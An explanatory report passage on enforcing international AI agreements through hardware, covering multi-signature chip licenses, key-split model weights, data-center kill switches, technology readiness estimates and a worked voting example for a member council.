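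Founders might let security repairs pass with fewer signatures, since the firmware can require different numbers for different kinds of update. But an update labeled a repair can change any part of the firmware, so an outvoted state would worry that the majority had labeled a new restriction this way. Someone would have to decide which updates were repairs, and states would fight over that decision.

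Partly because of this danger, Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies compliance would probably be more stable. Guarantee processors would report what the chips had done but would not block anything. If one state broke the rules, the others could immediately do the same, so the cheater would gain less of a lead. In their game, an agreement holds as long as the first state to cheat has at most about a 75 percent chance of winning the race. Locked chips could raise the chance above that, because the honest states would need time to unlock theirs.

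They see one case for enforcement, where a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for just a few hours and the others would have no time to respond. They don't consider this particularly plausible at present.

The choice affects how far a vote can constrain a state. When chips only verify compliance, a state that loses a vote can still go ahead, but it can't easily hide doing so. Other states would then have to enforce the vote through sabotage, sanctions or a renewed race.

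### Splitting a model among its founders

MacAskill's plan for an international AGI project, published by Forethought, gives the United States 52 percent of the equity. It includes two physical safeguards to stop the US from seizing the project once AGI exists. The first, "if technically feasible", is to encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and distribute parts to the nine founders. Two thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

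In 1979, Adi Shamir published a way to split a key so that, for example, any six of nine holders can rebuild it and five can learn nothing about it. Controlling the model after the founders unlock it is harder. A data center has to decrypt the weights to use them, and whoever controls the building could try to copy them. Founders that agree to one use might in effect be agreeing to every later use, unless hardware such as sealed enclosures kept the weights from leaving.

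Splitting the key also distributes power differently from the votes. The United States can block any decision alone by voting against it, but it is only one of the nine founders that share the key. Any four founders can keep the model locked, but the other eight could unlock it without the United States if they had a copy of the encrypted weights and somewhere to run them. They might, since half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States.

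The second safeguard is a set of kill switches in the project's data centers, to which the leaders of every founding country would have access. If any one of them can use a switch alone, each founder has a veto, whatever the treaty's voting rules are. For example, if the founders voted eight to one to deploy a model, the dissenting founder could prevent deployment by turning off the data centers, so the others would have to negotiate with that founder before the vote.

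The switch is more powerful than a veto over a vote because a founder can use it at any time, including after approval. If each of nine founders had an independent 1 percent chance of using it in a given year, the chance of a shutdown would be 9 percent. At 5 percent each, it would be 37 percent.

A switch that works by sending a stop signal has the weakness that Petrie and colleagues identified. Half of the data centers would be on American soil, and an American government that wanted to seize them could cut the line that carries the signal. A more reliable switch would let the data centers run only while every founder kept renewing the licenses, which is the same rule as requiring all nine approvers to sign. If the founders found this too risky, they could require six of nine to renew. Any four could then shut the project down by refusing, the same number that could keep the weights locked.

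### How ready the technology is

Phones already check that the manufacturer has signed their firmware, and Nvidia's H100 chip does something similar when it starts up, so counting signatures is the easy part of enforcing a vote through hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale of readiness. Off-switches built into chips received the second-lowest rating, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. Making a training run wait for several parties' signatures received the lowest, "speculative".

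Ansari's list of open questions includes what happens when a signatory doesn't respond. A government might collapse or lose its private key. If every approver must sign, the absent state has an accidental veto that could last forever, because changing the list of signers also requires its signature. Under a k-of-n rule, the other members could replace the absent state.

The hardest engineering problem is that the chip's owner physically possesses it. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes scattering thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block controls an essential circuit and stops it when the license runs out, so an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits next to them. Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5 percent of an H100's area.

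Petrie's main concern is a secret non-state project with a budget of around $1 billion. He treats a government openly unlocking chips it holds as a more ambitious threat, but that is the threat an authorizing body would face. He also warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips would stop working permanently. He recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, and issuing licenses that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't shut the chips down.

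Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips have them. If work had started at the end of 2026, they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then add it to existing chips, but they expected most other verification methods to need years of research.

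*Technical Options* recommends starting with the network cards that connect chips to one another, because outsiders could modify these more easily than the chips. It estimates that adapting an enclosure that reveals tampering would take 2 to 10 person-years, and designing an open-source guarantee processor 10 to 40. The research needed for a working system might cost $10 million to $100 million. That is little by the AI industry's standards, but installing the system in major data centers would require substantial cooperation from the companies that run them.

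Older chips would be a problem for years because, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), they would keep working with limited guarantees or none. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that there are 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. A state that lost a vote could use chips like these.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four include kill switches, four require an authority to approve training in advance, and three include licenses enforced by firmware. Their simpler last resort is for states to gather all their chips in monitored buildings, where someone can cut the power to a whole building from a single point. That could work with today's technology, but only while the host country gives outsiders access to the switch.

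### The example council with signed licenses

Suppose that chips in every member's data centers need a signed license for any large project, and that their ordinary rules also expire every three months. If the same number of signatures decides both, the results are:

| Signatures needed | American project | Members that can shut down every chip alone |
|---|---|---|
| All seven members | Fails | Any member |
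| 67 of 100 weighted votes | Passes | The United States |
| 51 of 100 weighted votes | Passes | None |
| The United States and China | Fails | The United States or China |

Under the first rule, India could stop the project by abstaining, and Russia could shut down every chip with only 4 of the 100 votes. Under the second rule, China could not block the American project or stop the United States from letting Chinese chips lapse.

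The council would do better with two voting rules. Large projects could require signatures from both the United States and China, while renewing the existing rules could take 51 votes. The American project would still need China's signature, but neither state could switch off the other's chips alone. To block renewal, the United States would need allies with at least 10 votes, and China would need allies with at least 30.
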